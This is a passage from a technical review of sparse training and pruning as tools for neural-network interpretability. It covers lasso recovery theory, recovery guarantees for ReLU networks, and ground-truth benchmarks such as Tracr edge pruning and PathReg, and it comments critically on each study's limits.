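| Penalty strength λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| True weights | 2 | 3 | 0 |

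At λ = 1, the distractor has replaced x₁ and has the largest weight. Below λ = ⅔, its weight is 3λ, so it reaches zero only when λ does. The distractor remains because using it reduces the penalty. A weight of 1.5 on x₃ supplies x₁ + x₂ with a penalty of 1.5λ, while separate weights of 1 on x₁ and x₂ have a penalty of 2λ. The swap also adds an error of 0.5e, but for a small enough swap, the squared error is tiny compared with the reduction in penalty.

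If the true weights are −2 and 3 instead, the total is 0 and the lasso can drop x₃. The correlations between the inputs are the same in both cases, so checking the condition also requires the signs of the true weights, which nobody knows in advance.

In some cases, the lasso is guaranteed to find the relevant inputs. If only one input is relevant, the lasso finds it as long as no other input is perfectly correlated with it. With five relevant inputs, it finds them if every correlation between inputs is below 1/9. When Zhao and Yu drew correlation matrices at random for 32 inputs, the condition held in 83 per cent of them with four relevant inputs, 22 per cent with eight and 1.3 per cent with sixteen. With 64 relevant inputs out of 256, it never held in 1,000 draws. Real correlations follow other patterns, but genes that rise and fall together, like those in the Patch-seq data, are the kind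 of input that can make the lasso select the wrong ones.

Pruning can correct some of these errors. At λ = 0.1, a threshold of 1 would remove x₃ and keep the other two inputs. Zhao and Yu note that with few inputs and plenty of data, thresholding an ordinary regression finds the right inputs without any penalty. This doesn't work when there are more inputs than examples, because ordinary regression then has no unique solution.

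### Choosing inputs to a deep network

Zhao and Yu trace the failure to shrinkage of the true weights, which leaves a gap in the fit that the distractor fills. The adaptive lasso reduces this shrinkage by penalising a weight less if it was large in an earlier fit. Dinh and Ho applied this idea to networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response, in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020). They extended the result to deep networks in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

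Their method trains the network twice. The first run uses a group penalty in which each group contains all the weights leaving one input. The second run divides each input's penalty by a power of the norm its group reached in the first:

R(w) = Σₖ ‖wₖ‖ / ‖ŵₖ‖^γ

In the experiments, γ is 2. An input is then penalized at a quarter of the usual rate if its group had a norm of 2 at the end of the first run, and at 100 times the usual rate if the norm was 0.1.

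Dinh and Ho assume that a network of the same architecture generated the data, with noise. They prove that as the number of examples grows, the probability that the second run keeps exactly the relevant inputs approaches 1. The inputs may be strongly but not perfectly correlated. The activation function must be analytic (very smooth), which excludes ReLU, and training must reach the global minimum of the penalised loss.

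The theorem concerns inputs because different inner weights can produce the same function. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the function, and neither does flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. If a neuron has no outgoing weights, its incoming weights can be anything. But every network that computes the true function must have a nonzero weight leaving each relevant input, or its output couldn't depend on that input. Setting all the weights that leave an irrelevant input to zero doesn't change such a network's function, and it lowers the penalty. Neither argument works for a hidden neuron, because neuron 7 may compute something different in each network, while input 7 is always the same measurement.

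Dinh and Ho compared the two-stage method with the plain group penalty on 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 examples each. The data came from networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and 50 inputs, ten of them relevant. Although this is the kind of network the theorem assumes, the two-stage method found exactly the right ten inputs in only 63 datasets. The plain penalty never did. In one run, both methods dropped every input. In the rest, the plain penalty kept all the relevant inputs but also some irrelevant ones, while the two-stage method's mistake was usually to drop a relevant input. Dinh and Ho counted an input as removed only if its weights were exactly zero, so treating very small weights as zero might have corrected many of the plain penalty's runs.

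### Recovering weights inside the network

Identifying individual weights takes stronger assumptions than identifying inputs. In *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*, Li, Wang and Ding (2023) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and output weights of 1 or −1. Fixing the output weights removes the freedom to rescale neurons. Among such networks that fit the data to within the noise level, they choose the one whose first-layer weights have the smallest L1 norm. They prove that, apart from the order of the neurons, its weights are close to those of the network that generated the data, and identical if there is no noise.

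The guarantee requires independent, normally distributed inputs, the right number of neurons, and neuron weight vectors that point in clearly different directions. The required number of examples grows slowly with the number of inputs, but in proportion to the thirteenth power of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies the required examples by at least 8,192. Li and colleagues also do not prove that training finds the network with the smallest norm. In simulations with 500 examples and 100 inputs, ten of them relevant, an L1 penalty on the first layer found all ten and wrongly kept 0.75 others on average. With heavy noise, it found 7.8 and wrongly kept 12.3. These tests scored the choice of inputs, not whether the hidden weights were right.

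Weight decay can also recover a simple model, although it doesn't set individual weights to zero. For a neuron with incoming weights u and output weight v, the weight decay penalty is ‖u‖² + v². Rescaling u and v without changing the neuron's output can reduce this to 2‖u‖|v|, which acts as a group penalty on the whole neuron. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show when the best-fitting network with the smallest weight decay penalty contains only the neurons that generated the data. In one case, the data come from a linear model, and the network has a direct linear connection from inputs to output alongside its ReLU neurons. For random normal inputs, all the ReLU neurons drop out if there are more than twice as many examples as input features, and recovery fails if there are fewer. This guarantee applies to whole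 neurons, and each remaining neuron can still use every input feature, so it doesn't produce a sparse set of paths.

### An algorithm that comes with a guarantee

In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) describe their theorem as the first recovery guarantee for sparse ReLU networks. Li and colleagues had already shown that an L1 criterion can identify the right weights, so the main advance is a practical procedure that provably finds them.

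The network has one hidden layer, one output and no biases:

y = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(uⱼ · x)

Once we know which neurons are on, the output depends only on the path values. In y = 3ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), each path value is an incoming weight times the output weight that follows it, so the path values are 6, −3, −1 and 1.

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci list candidate activation patterns, because which neurons will be on isn't known before training. A pattern records the examples on which a neuron is on. They build a table A with one column for every combination of a pattern and an input. Each column contains the input's value on the examples where the pattern is on, and zero on the others. Finding the network then becomes a linear regression, y = Aw, where A has a huge number of columns and w has only s nonzero weights.

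They solve it by iterative hard thresholding:

1. Compute the current prediction Aw and its error on every example.
2. Change all the weights by one gradient step on the squared error.
3. Keep the s̃ weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Repeat.

In one line, with η as the step size and H as the operation in step 3:

w ← H(w − η Aᵀ(Aw − y))

The procedure uses no L1 penalty. It resembles the hard limit that Gao and colleagues use for language models, though their networks are far outside the theorem's setting.

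The theorem assumes noiseless data from a planted network, meaning one whose weights the researchers chose in advance. The inputs are independent and normally distributed. The theorem covers two kinds of planted network. In the first, every neuron has the same number of incoming weights, each 1 or −1, and the output weights can take any value. In the second, the incoming weights can be any real numbers, the output weights are 1 or −1, and the number of incoming weights per neuron must stay within certain limits.

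These assumptions keep the patterns apart. Every pattern must be on for a minimum share of the examples, and any two must differ on at least a share γ of them. If two patterns were almost the same, their columns for a given input would be near copies, which would cause the same problem the lasso has with correlated inputs. As stated, the theorem also requires a complete list of patterns. For real-valued weights, this conflicts with the separation rule, because nudging a neuron's weights until one more example switches it on produces a new pattern that differs from the old one on that example alone. The appendix uses shorter lists, either all the patterns that weights of 1 and −1 can produce or a random sample large enough to probably include the planted ones.

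Exact recovery here means that the algorithm recovers the input at the start of each path, the examples on which the path is active, and the path's value, with an error that falls below any chosen tolerance after enough steps. The order of the neurons is irrelevant because each neuron is identified by its pattern, and rescaling a neuron doesn't matter because it leaves the path values unchanged. Because s̃ has to be larger than s, surplus weights remain, which shrink towards zero but still have to be pruned.

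The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. It requires s̃ to be at least 32(β/α)² × s, where β/α is at least 1 and grows as the columns become more alike. For a planted network with ten nonzero weights, the algorithm must therefore keep at least 320. The proof's bound on α is useful only if the number of examples exceeds (2s̃ + s)⁴, which is about 180 billion in this case. The bound on β grows with s̃, so keeping more weights also raises the number that must be kept. Substituting this bound into the requirement shows that both can hold only if any two patterns differ on more than 99.99 per cent of the examples, which is impossible with three or more patterns. The published bounds therefore don't establish recovery for networks with three or more neurons, though it may still work because the true β may be well below its bound.

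### Planted networks and handwritten digits

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci tested their algorithm by generating 50,000 examples from random sparse networks with 100 inputs and fitting new networks of the same shape and sparsity. They compared it with iterative magnitude pruning, which starts with a dense network and repeatedly trains it, deletes the smallest 10 per cent of its weights and resets the others to their starting values. With ten outputs, ten hidden neurons and ten nonzero weights, their algorithm took 3 seconds and had a typical error of about 0.4 per cent of the largest output, compared with 28 seconds and about 6 per cent for pruning.

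With one output, ten hidden neurons and 500 nonzero weights, the algorithm matched the planted network's outputs to the limits of computer arithmetic. These scores measure how well the outputs fit, and Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci don't report how many recovered weights match the planted ones. In a network with one hidden layer, a perfect fit is still good indirect evidence that the weights match, because each neuron bends the function along its own boundary and a different set of neurons would usually bend it in different places. An error of 0.4 per cent is much weaker evidence.

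The version that worked also differs from the one in the theorem. It starts with one random pattern per hidden neuron and updates the patterns as the weights change, whereas the theorem uses a long fixed list. It keeps s weights, not the larger s̃. The proof does not cover the updates, but the success depended on them. In the test with 500 weights, updating the patterns at least every four steps gave the perfect fit within 100 steps, while never updating them left an error of about 10 per cent.

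On MNIST, a network with a single neuron connected to a single pixel distinguished zeros from ones with 98.85 per cent accuracy. Iterative pruning to the same size did no better than chance. With ten hidden neurons and 1,000 weights, the algorithm classified all ten digits with 88.7 per cent accuracy, against 77.7 per cent for pruning, but took about three times as long. These are good results for such small networks, but there is no planted network to compare them with. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so another pixel might have worked nearly as well. The tiny network certainly uses this single path, but the path may reveal little about what else separates a zero from a one.

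### From planted networks to real ones

The guarantees for individual weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci fit planted networks with two hidden layers by training one layer at a time, but they had no theorem for that case. Better constants wouldn't be enough to extend the guarantees to deeper networks, because networks with different paths can compute the same function, as in Zhang and Bölcskei's identity. A recovery theorem for deep networks would need a further rule for choosing among them, and the sparsest network may not be the one that generated the data.

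The most common method, an L1 penalty with ordinary gradient descent, also lacks a guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that the ideal L1 solution is correct, but not that gradient descent reaches it. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci analyse an algorithm from start to finish, but it uses a hard limit on a reformulated problem. Joining the two results would require proving that gradient descent on the L1-penalised loss avoids bad local minima.

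The assumption that a sparse network generated the data is harder to defend outside simulations. Photographs and sentences don't come from a small ReLU network, so there are no true weights to recover. A sparse network may still predict such data well, but its paths may reflect the penalty, the starting weights and the correlations among inputs as much as the task.

That assumption also determines which of the three targets a recovery theorem addresses. Input selection concerns only one part of the task's structure, namely which inputs matter. Weight recovery covers both the task and the sparse network, because the planted network defines the task and the trained network ends up with the same paths. On real data, the structure of the task and the paths in the sparse network can differ, as in the example of two networks that output the larger of two numbers by different routes. None of these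 theorems covers dense networks. A sparse network could learn from a dense network's outputs, but then the network generating the data would not be sparse.

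## Tests on small networks where the answer is known

Real data rarely meet the conditions of the recovery theorems, but researchers can still test sparse training on problems whose answer they know. This answer, called the ground truth, can describe a task or a network. To test whether paths reveal the structure of a task, researchers train a network on data generated from a known formula and check which inputs the recovered paths combine. Testing whether paths reveal a mechanism requires a network whose workings are already known, usually because someone built it to work that way.

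### Marking the answer

Suppose a network has 20 candidate paths, of which 5 are true, and a method returns 6 paths, including 4 of the true ones. Its precision, the share of returned paths that are true, is 4/6, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of true paths that it returns, is 4/5, or 0.80. Both numbers are needed to judge a method, because returning all 20 paths gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, and returning only one path, if it is true, gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2.

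Both numbers depend on the cutoff. Many methods score every candidate, so the area under the ROC curve (AUC) can measure the whole ranking without choosing a single cutoff. The curve plots recall against the share of false candidates accepted as the cutoff loosens. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true candidate ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Five true paths and 15 false ones make 75 such pairs, so if the true path ranks higher in 69 of them, the AUC is 0.92. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5.

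Precision and recall should also be compared with chance. Picking 6 of the 20 paths at random finds 1.5 true ones on average, which gives a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.30. Another useful control is to apply the method to a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so any score above chance must come from the method or the network's layout. Repeating the training from several starting points shows whether a good score was luck. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the result is right, because the runs can all make the same mistake. In Zhao and Yu's example, the lasso keeps the distractor however much data it gets.

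Because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, checking complete paths requires first matching the trained network's neurons to the planted network's, for instance by comparing their activations on the same inputs. Most tests avoid this step by checking something coarser than a path, such as which inputs reach the output or which inputs meet at the same neuron.

### Inputs that act together

In an early test of this kind, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, trained networks with an L1 penalty on ten known formulas and tried to recover which inputs interact. A set of inputs interacts if the formula cannot be split into a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), x₁ and x₂ interact, and so do x₂, x₃ and x₄ together. x₁ and x₃ both affect the result but don't interact.

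If two inputs interact, their paths must meet at a hidden neuron. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, so if no neuron there depended on both inputs, each term would leave one of them out and the inputs could not interact. Paths can also meet when the inputs don't interact. For example, both neurons in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) combine the two inputs, but the output is x₁ + x₂.

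In a dense network, every pair of inputs meets at every first-layer neuron, so Tsang and colleagues scored the strength of each meeting:

score of inputs i and j = Σₕ (flow from h to the output) × min(|wᵢₕ|, |wⱼₕ|)

The sum runs over the neurons h in the first hidden layer, and the flow is the usual sum of products of absolute weights. In the network from the pruning example, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has an output weight of 1.5 and h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₂ + 0.02x₃) has an output weight of −1. The pair x₁ and x₂ scores 1.5, and the pair x₂ and x₃ scores 0.02. The pair x₁ and x₃ scores 0 because no hidden neuron receives both. Like other flow scores, this one doesn't change when you rescale a neuron.

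The researchers chose the minimum after comparing six kinds of average on the same ten formulas they used for the main results, which makes those results look slightly better than they should. The choice has some independent support, because they also showed that the interaction strength in a single ReLU neuron with two inputs is nearly proportional to the smaller weight.

Their networks had ten inputs and four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 neurons, for a total of about 22,600 weights and 168 million paths. They tuned the strength of the L1 penalty on held-out data and pruned nothing, since the method only ranks the 45 pairs of inputs. Its AUC averaged 0.92 over the ten formulas, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a method based on regression trees, and 0.72 for a classical analysis of variance. On one formula, whose terms include 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) and x₈x₉x₁₀, the method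 ranked every true pair above every false one.

A network has to represent the separate effect of each input somewhere, and if it uses shared neurons for this, unrelated inputs appear to interact. Tsang and colleagues therefore tried adding a small side network for each input. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one formula but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another. The second formula contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), in which all three inputs interact, but the side networks approximated it by adding together three separate curves, one for each input. The missing interaction counted as an error because it is in the formula, but the method may have correctly described what that network learned.

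Tsang and colleagues also compared penalties, using 100,000 examples and the version with side networks. The average AUC was 0.94 with L1, 0.94 with weight decay, and 0.95 with a group penalty on the weights leaving each input. The variation was about 0.03, so the three penalties performed about equally well. Weight decay doesn't produce zeros, so the method recovered the task's structure just as well from networks that were not sparse. This is evidence against crediting sparse training with the result, though a sparsity penalty may still make the wiring easier for a person to follow.

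In a larger test with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 examples and 950 true pairs, the L1-trained network reached an AUC of 0.984. With nearly 500,000 candidate pairs, this means that, on average, about 8,000 false pairs ranked above each true pair. A minority of true pairs with very weak interactions, ranked near the bottom of the list, could account for most of that average, and the top of the list may have been accurate. The AUC alone doesn't show whether it was, so a study with this many candidates should also report precision.

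Two other failures limit what the method can recover. When inputs were correlated, it missed some interactions and reported others that didn't exist, as the theory of the lasso would suggest. It also tended to report x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains three interacting pairs, as a single interaction among three inputs. Tsang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had interpreted the weights incorrectly or the network had merged the pairs. A test against the task can't settle this, because it provides no ground truth for what the network learned.

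### Fewer weights, same inputs

The number of zero weights in a network is a poor guide to which inputs it uses. *Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Aliee, Richter and colleagues, 2022) compared penalties on single weights with penalties on whole paths. It used neural ODEs, which learn how fast a system changes at each moment. A numerical solver then adds up the changes to predict the system's later states.

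The known system had three variables, each with a position and a velocity:

acceleration of x₀ = −1.5x₀ − 0.5v₀

acceleration of x₁ = −2.7x₁ − v₁

acceleration of x₂ = −2x₂ − v₀ − v₁ − 0.1v₂

A network for this system has six inputs and three outputs, so there are 18 possible links, eight of which are real. A network that uses any of the other ten has learned the wrong law, even if it predicts the training data well.

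Aliee and colleagues used an L0 penalty to make individual weights zero. It gives each weight an on/off gate with a learned probability of being open, and penalizes the expected number of open gates. Unlike L1, it doesn't shrink the weights that remain. They also tested two penalties on paths. C-NODE, an earlier method, multiplies the absolute weights along each path and penalizes the sum of these products over all paths, which is the total flow F from the section on pruning. Their own method, PathReg, adds gates to this and penalizes the expected number of paths on which every gate is open. The comparison also included a group penalty on the weights leaving each input, with a separate network for each output.

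| Penalty | Weights at zero | Links reported absent | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 47.9% | 0.0032 |
| L0 on single weights | 49.6% | 0% | 0.033 |
| Group penalty on inputs | 6.0% | 61.1% | 0.0015 |
| C-NODE, on paths | 16.7% | 75.5% | 0.00041 |
| PathReg, on paths | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.00039 |

Only the two networks with path penalties learned the true equations. The L0 network had the most zeros but still connected every input to every output.

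An input can stay connected to an output even after training removes many of the weights. The study used hidden layers of 20 or 100 neurons, depending on input size. With two layers of 20, each input has 400 paths to each output. If half the weights are removed at random, a path with three weights has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving, so about 50 of the 400 remain. Disconnecting the input from the output requires a zero on every path between them, and a penalty on individual weights doesn't specifically favor that arrangement.

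The L0 network also fitted its training data about 150 times worse than the network with no penalty, so it may simply have trained badly, which weakens the comparison in the table. The percentages of absent links are odd too. Ten absent links out of 18 would be 56 per cent, but the two networks that learned the true equations have 75.5 per cent, and the network with no penalty already has 47.9 per cent. The study may have counted links differently. The recovered coefficients and the forecasts are firmer evidence than these percentages.

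On real data, the ranking of the methods partly reversed. Aliee and colleagues trained networks on the activity of 529 genes in human bone marrow cells and classed some links between genes as spurious because they had no biological support. PathReg removed 89 per cent of the spurious links, L0 removed 81 per cent and C-NODE removed only 32 per cent. So a penalty on individual weights, such as L0, can disconnect inputs if it removes enough weights. The L0 network had lost 84 per cent of its weights. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, deleting weights at random at that rate would still leave about 40 paths between each pair of genes, so the zeros must have been concentrated on particular inputs or neurons.

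Removing a high share of spurious links doesn't show that a method can tell real links from spurious ones. PathReg removed 88 per cent of all links and almost the same share of spurious ones. For L0, the figures were 80 and 81 per cent. If nearly all possible links are spurious, the two shares will be close even for an accurate method. The share of real links kept, or recall, would distinguish an accurate method from random deletion. Aliee and colleagues note that both methods kept several genes known to regulate red blood cells, which is encouraging but doesn't measure recall.

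### Formulas with known modules

A formula can also show how a calculation divides into parts. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, looked for such modules in small fully connected networks. They placed the neurons at fixed points in a plane and multiplied the L1 penalty on each weight by the length of its connection:

penalty = λ × Σ (length of connection) × |w|

The method penalizes long connections more, so neurons that work together tend to end up side by side. Every 200 steps it also swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring. Swapping leaves the network's function unchanged, and it brings neurons that work together closer when gradient descent has left them far apart. If the penalty ignores sideways distance, it is an ordinary L1 penalty.

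Liu and colleagues compared plain L1 with the length penalty and swaps on a pair of outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. A tidy solution would compute each product separately, then add and subtract them. With plain L1, the network was fairly sparse but didn't divide the work this way. With the length penalty and swaps, it split into two parallel modules and had a lower test loss.

Three more tests used formulas with other kinds of structure. The first had two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and the network split into two parts that shared no inputs. The second had three outputs, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one layer of the network had only three active neurons, each corresponding to one of the squares. For the third, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), everything passed through a single neuron that closely tracked the quantity under the square root. Sparse training also made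 the networks less accurate. The loss rose by about a quarter on the first formula, nearly eightfold on the second and about elevenfold on the third, though it stayed small in absolute terms.

These results concern the structure of the task, and they are more impressive as pictures than as measurements. Liu and colleagues judged the modules by eye and gave no precision or recall. They also did no pruning before drawing the diagrams. They drew every weight with a thickness proportional to its size, so the diagrams look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible, and the cutoff depends on what a reader can see. A module that matches the formula can still compute it in a way the formula doesn't suggest. For example, their networks approximated x² on the range from −1 to 1 by adding a straight line to a scaled copy of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

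Two other tests by Liu and colleagues show how a match can mislead. One task was to combine two reorderings of four objects. Each of the 24 reorderings corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, which a 3 × 3 matrix can describe with nine numbers. The trained network used exactly nine active components to represent each reordering, as expected if it used these matrices. But the best linear map from the matrices to the components left 56 per cent of the components' squared size unexplained. This suggests that the components encoded something other than the matrices, or at least something more complicated.

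The other task was addition modulo 59, in which the count starts again from zero after 58. A network with two hidden layers formed three modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. However, adding noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights changed the connections from the second hidden layer to the output, though it left the modules mostly in place. Other starting weights produced different numbers of modules, usually odd numbers. A single training run therefore could not show which connections the task required.

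### Two skills in one network

The networks described so far each learned a single formula. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task with known subtasks to test whether pruning can pick out the connections that belong to one skill in a network that has learned several. The input is a string of 24 bits. Each of the six subtasks has one control bit and three data bits. If one control bit is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones among that subtask's data bits is odd or even. If three control bits are on, it must do the same for all nine data bits of those subtasks together.

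Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on both simple and combined subtasks, with no sparsity penalty. Skill A is the combination of the first three subtasks, and skill B is the combination of the last three. The two skills use different data bits, so a network could handle them with separate neurons. They scored each neuron by how much ablating it changed the loss on skill A, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and then tested the network on both skills.

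The skills were not separate. Performance on skill A fell quickly as the researchers pruned neurons, but it recovered after 1,000 further training steps. When they pruned as many neurons as they could while keeping skill A recoverable, a similar amount of training often restored some of skill B as well. They argue that 1,000 steps is too few to learn a combined subtask from scratch, so part of the mechanism for skill B must have survived. In a larger version of the task, none of 40 networks trained only on a combined subtask learned it within two billion examples. How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning for skill A permanently removed skill B.

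They then trained the dense network for another 10,000 steps on skill A alone, with a group penalty that treated all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as one group. Afterwards they could prune the network much further without losing skill A, and none of the retraining they tried recovered skill B. The diagram of the network, which had shown many tangled connections, now showed a few clear ones.

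The experiment doesn't show that the penalty uncovered the connections skill A had been using all along. The extra training rewarded only skill A and penalized unneeded neurons, so it could have moved the skill into fewer neurons. Michaud and colleagues describe the aim as making features "less distributed". The first half of the study found that skills in the dense network had no neat location. The second half produced a sparse network whose wiring may differ from the original's. Both halves measured accuracy on the two skills and did not score individual paths.

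### Networks built from programs

Checking a recovered mechanism requires knowing how the network works. This is known for the planted networks in the previous section, but the published scores for the recovery algorithm measure the fit of its outputs, not its paths. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, provides another set of known networks. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and small feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. Because the program determines what each component does, the connections that carry the calculation are known.

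In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, tested a pruning method on two compiled programs. One computes what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and its transformer has two layers. The other reverses a list and has three. The method leaves the weights alone and learns a mask over the connections between components:

1. Give each connection a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps it and 0 replaces its signal with a substitute.
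2. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent so that the outputs stay close to those of the full network.
3. Use an L0 penalty to push the share of connections at zero towards a target.
4. At the end, round each number to 0 or 1.

On both programs, the method found exactly the right connections, with a precision and recall of 1. This is the clearest success in any of these tests, and it concerns the network's mechanism as well as its performance on the task. The weights are frozen, so the penalty cannot reroute the calculation, whereas it could in the experiment with two skills.

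The success is also narrow. The test covered only two programs, and both networks were tiny. Each connection joins whole components, so it stands for a great many weights. The test did not involve paths through single neurons. The compiler also gives each variable in the program its own place, so superposition doesn't arise. Finally, the correct answer depends on the substitute signal. Bhaskar and colleagues used zeros for the compiled networks, but a different kind of ablation can change the list of true connections, as it did for the connection that carries only word positions. They caution that a circuit can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its calculation, and that researchers need better metrics to detect this.

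InterpBench is a collection of small transformers designed to make the ground truth more realistic. Each network is trained by gradient descent so that some of its components play the roles in a chosen circuit, with a penalty on any effect that the remaining components have on the output. The resulting network has a known circuit and weights that look more like those of ordinary training. Such networks would also make a good test for L1 and group penalties, but sparse training changes the weights, so it could replace the known circuit with another one. A researcher would have to compare the circuit found after sparse training with the original, and a low score could mean either that the method misread the network or that the network had learned a new mechanism.

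### What pruning keeps of a dense network

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) directly measured how much of a dense network's mechanism survives pruning. The task uses clauses of four inputs each, and the correct output is "true" if all four inputs of at least one clause are on.

Networks trained on this task develop recognisable patterns of weights. A neuron that counts towards "true" often has positive weights from all four inputs of a clause, so it works like a soft "and". A neuron that counts against "true" tends to have one positive and three negative weights, so it responds when one input is on without the others. A network with 32 hidden neurons has about a hundred such patterns, and a single neuron can hold one for each of several clauses. The researchers can list every pattern with its neuron and clause,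 so they can check which ones a pruned network shares with the dense one.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained a dense network with 512 weights in its first layer, ranked the weights by a score similar to Optimal Brain Damage, and deleted half. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained the network again. They did not use an L1 or group penalty. As a control, they trained networks with a random half of the weights missing. The results are averages over five seeds and three versions of the task's input layer.

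| First layer | Weights | Test accuracy | Dense network's patterns recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 512 | 0.771 | |
| Random half | 256 | 0.736 | 20% |
| Selected half, weights reset | 256 | 0.767 | 53% |
| Selected half, trained weights kept, then retrained | 256 | 0.790 | 61% |

The pruned network with reset weights almost matched the dense one in accuracy and recovered just over half of its patterns. It had about as many patterns as the dense network, so its precision was also around 0.5, and roughly half of the patterns a researcher found in it would be absent from the dense network. In the random control, a fifth of the patterns matched by chance. Pruning therefore preserves information about the dense network's mechanism well beyond chance, but much less than the pruned network's accuracy would lead one to expect.

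The most accurate network in the table was not the most faithful copy of the dense network, either. This network, which kept its trained weights, shared 63 per cent of the dense network's patterns and had an accuracy of 0.761 before its final training. Retraining raised its accuracy to 0.790, above the dense network's, while the share of matching patterns fell to 61 per cent. The fall is within the margin of error, but the gain in accuracy didn't come from copying the dense network more closely.

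Retraining often moves a pattern to a different neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit argue that this preserves what matters, since the network still detects the same clause in the same way. Recall was consistently higher when they used a looser standard, counting a pattern as recovered if it appeared on any neuron. That standard seems right for learning which calculations the dense network performs, but it would not help in deciding where to intervene in that network, because the path now runs through another neuron. A match on any of 32 neurons is also more likely to happen by chance.

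Sparse weights are also hard to read in these networks because a separate layer mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden neurons, imitating the earlier layers of a deep network. Each weight into a hidden neuron therefore carries a blend of many inputs, and deleting it changes the neuron's response to all of them. The patterns appear only after multiplying the two layers' weight matrices, and the first-layer weights alone show no visible structure. In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept the quarter of the weights that were largest after training and reset them to their starting values. The network already had an accuracy of 0.856 before any retraining, because deleting the other weights had created new patterns. A sparse set of connections is easy to read only if the signals entering it already stand for separate things. That is often true of a network's original inputs, but it is not guaranteed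 at the later layers of a deep network.

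## Small pruned networks read by eye

Each input to a network usually stands for one thing, such as the brightness of a pixel or the speed of a cart. If the network is small enough, researchers can prune it, draw every remaining connection and try to follow the connections from input to output. They seldom have a ground truth to check their reading against, so they judge it by whether a person can explain how the network works. Hassibi and Stork hoped in 1992 that pruning would make networks easier to interpret, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the progress since then as limited.

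### A digit classifier drawn in full

In 2020, a group of researchers drew a digit classifier like the one whose paths the first section counted, with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each. Before pruning, it had 26,432 weights and classified more than 95 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly. The researchers deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained the network again. They used no L1 or group penalty.

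The pruned network had 539 weights, about 2 per cent of the original number, and an accuracy of 90.5 per cent. The researchers drew its whole calculation as a graph, with vertices for the arithmetic steps and edges for the numbers passed between them. The graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and they could learn little from it.

Two changes made the drawing easier to read. The first replaced the incoming connections of each neuron in the first hidden layer with a small picture of its weight on every pixel, which was possible because these neurons connect directly to pixels. The second was to draw a separate graph for each digit, which is easier to follow but hides the neurons that several digits share. Some of the pictures showed recognisable shapes, while others looked like scattered dots. The later layers were still hard to follow.

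Pruning the first layer had made the network little easier to read, because a picture of a neuron's weights is no harder to look at when every pixel has a weight. The researchers therefore pruned the network again but left the first layer whole. The new network kept 95 per cent of its weights and reached 93.5 per cent accuracy. Since the first layer holds 25,088 of the weights, no more than about 150 of the 1,344 weights in the later layers can have survived. The researchers found this network clearer than the first one, although it had almost 50 times as many weights. The pictures became harder to interpret, but it was easy to follow each neuron's output through the later layers.

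*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) similarly keeps the earlier layers of a full-sized image classifier dense and makes only the final layer sparse, using a penalty that combines L1 and weight decay. Cassano and colleagues cite it as evidence that such networks can be easier to debug.

The 2020 drawings could also show the numbers the network computed for a single image. For an image of a 1, the score for 0 was low mainly because one neuron responded to ink in the middle, where a 0 is empty. An image of a 6 activated some of the neurons that favour 0, but the same neuron outweighed them. This account is exact, because the graph contains every step of the calculation. For the same reason, the graph grows with the network and soon becomes too large to read.

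### Why counting weights misleads

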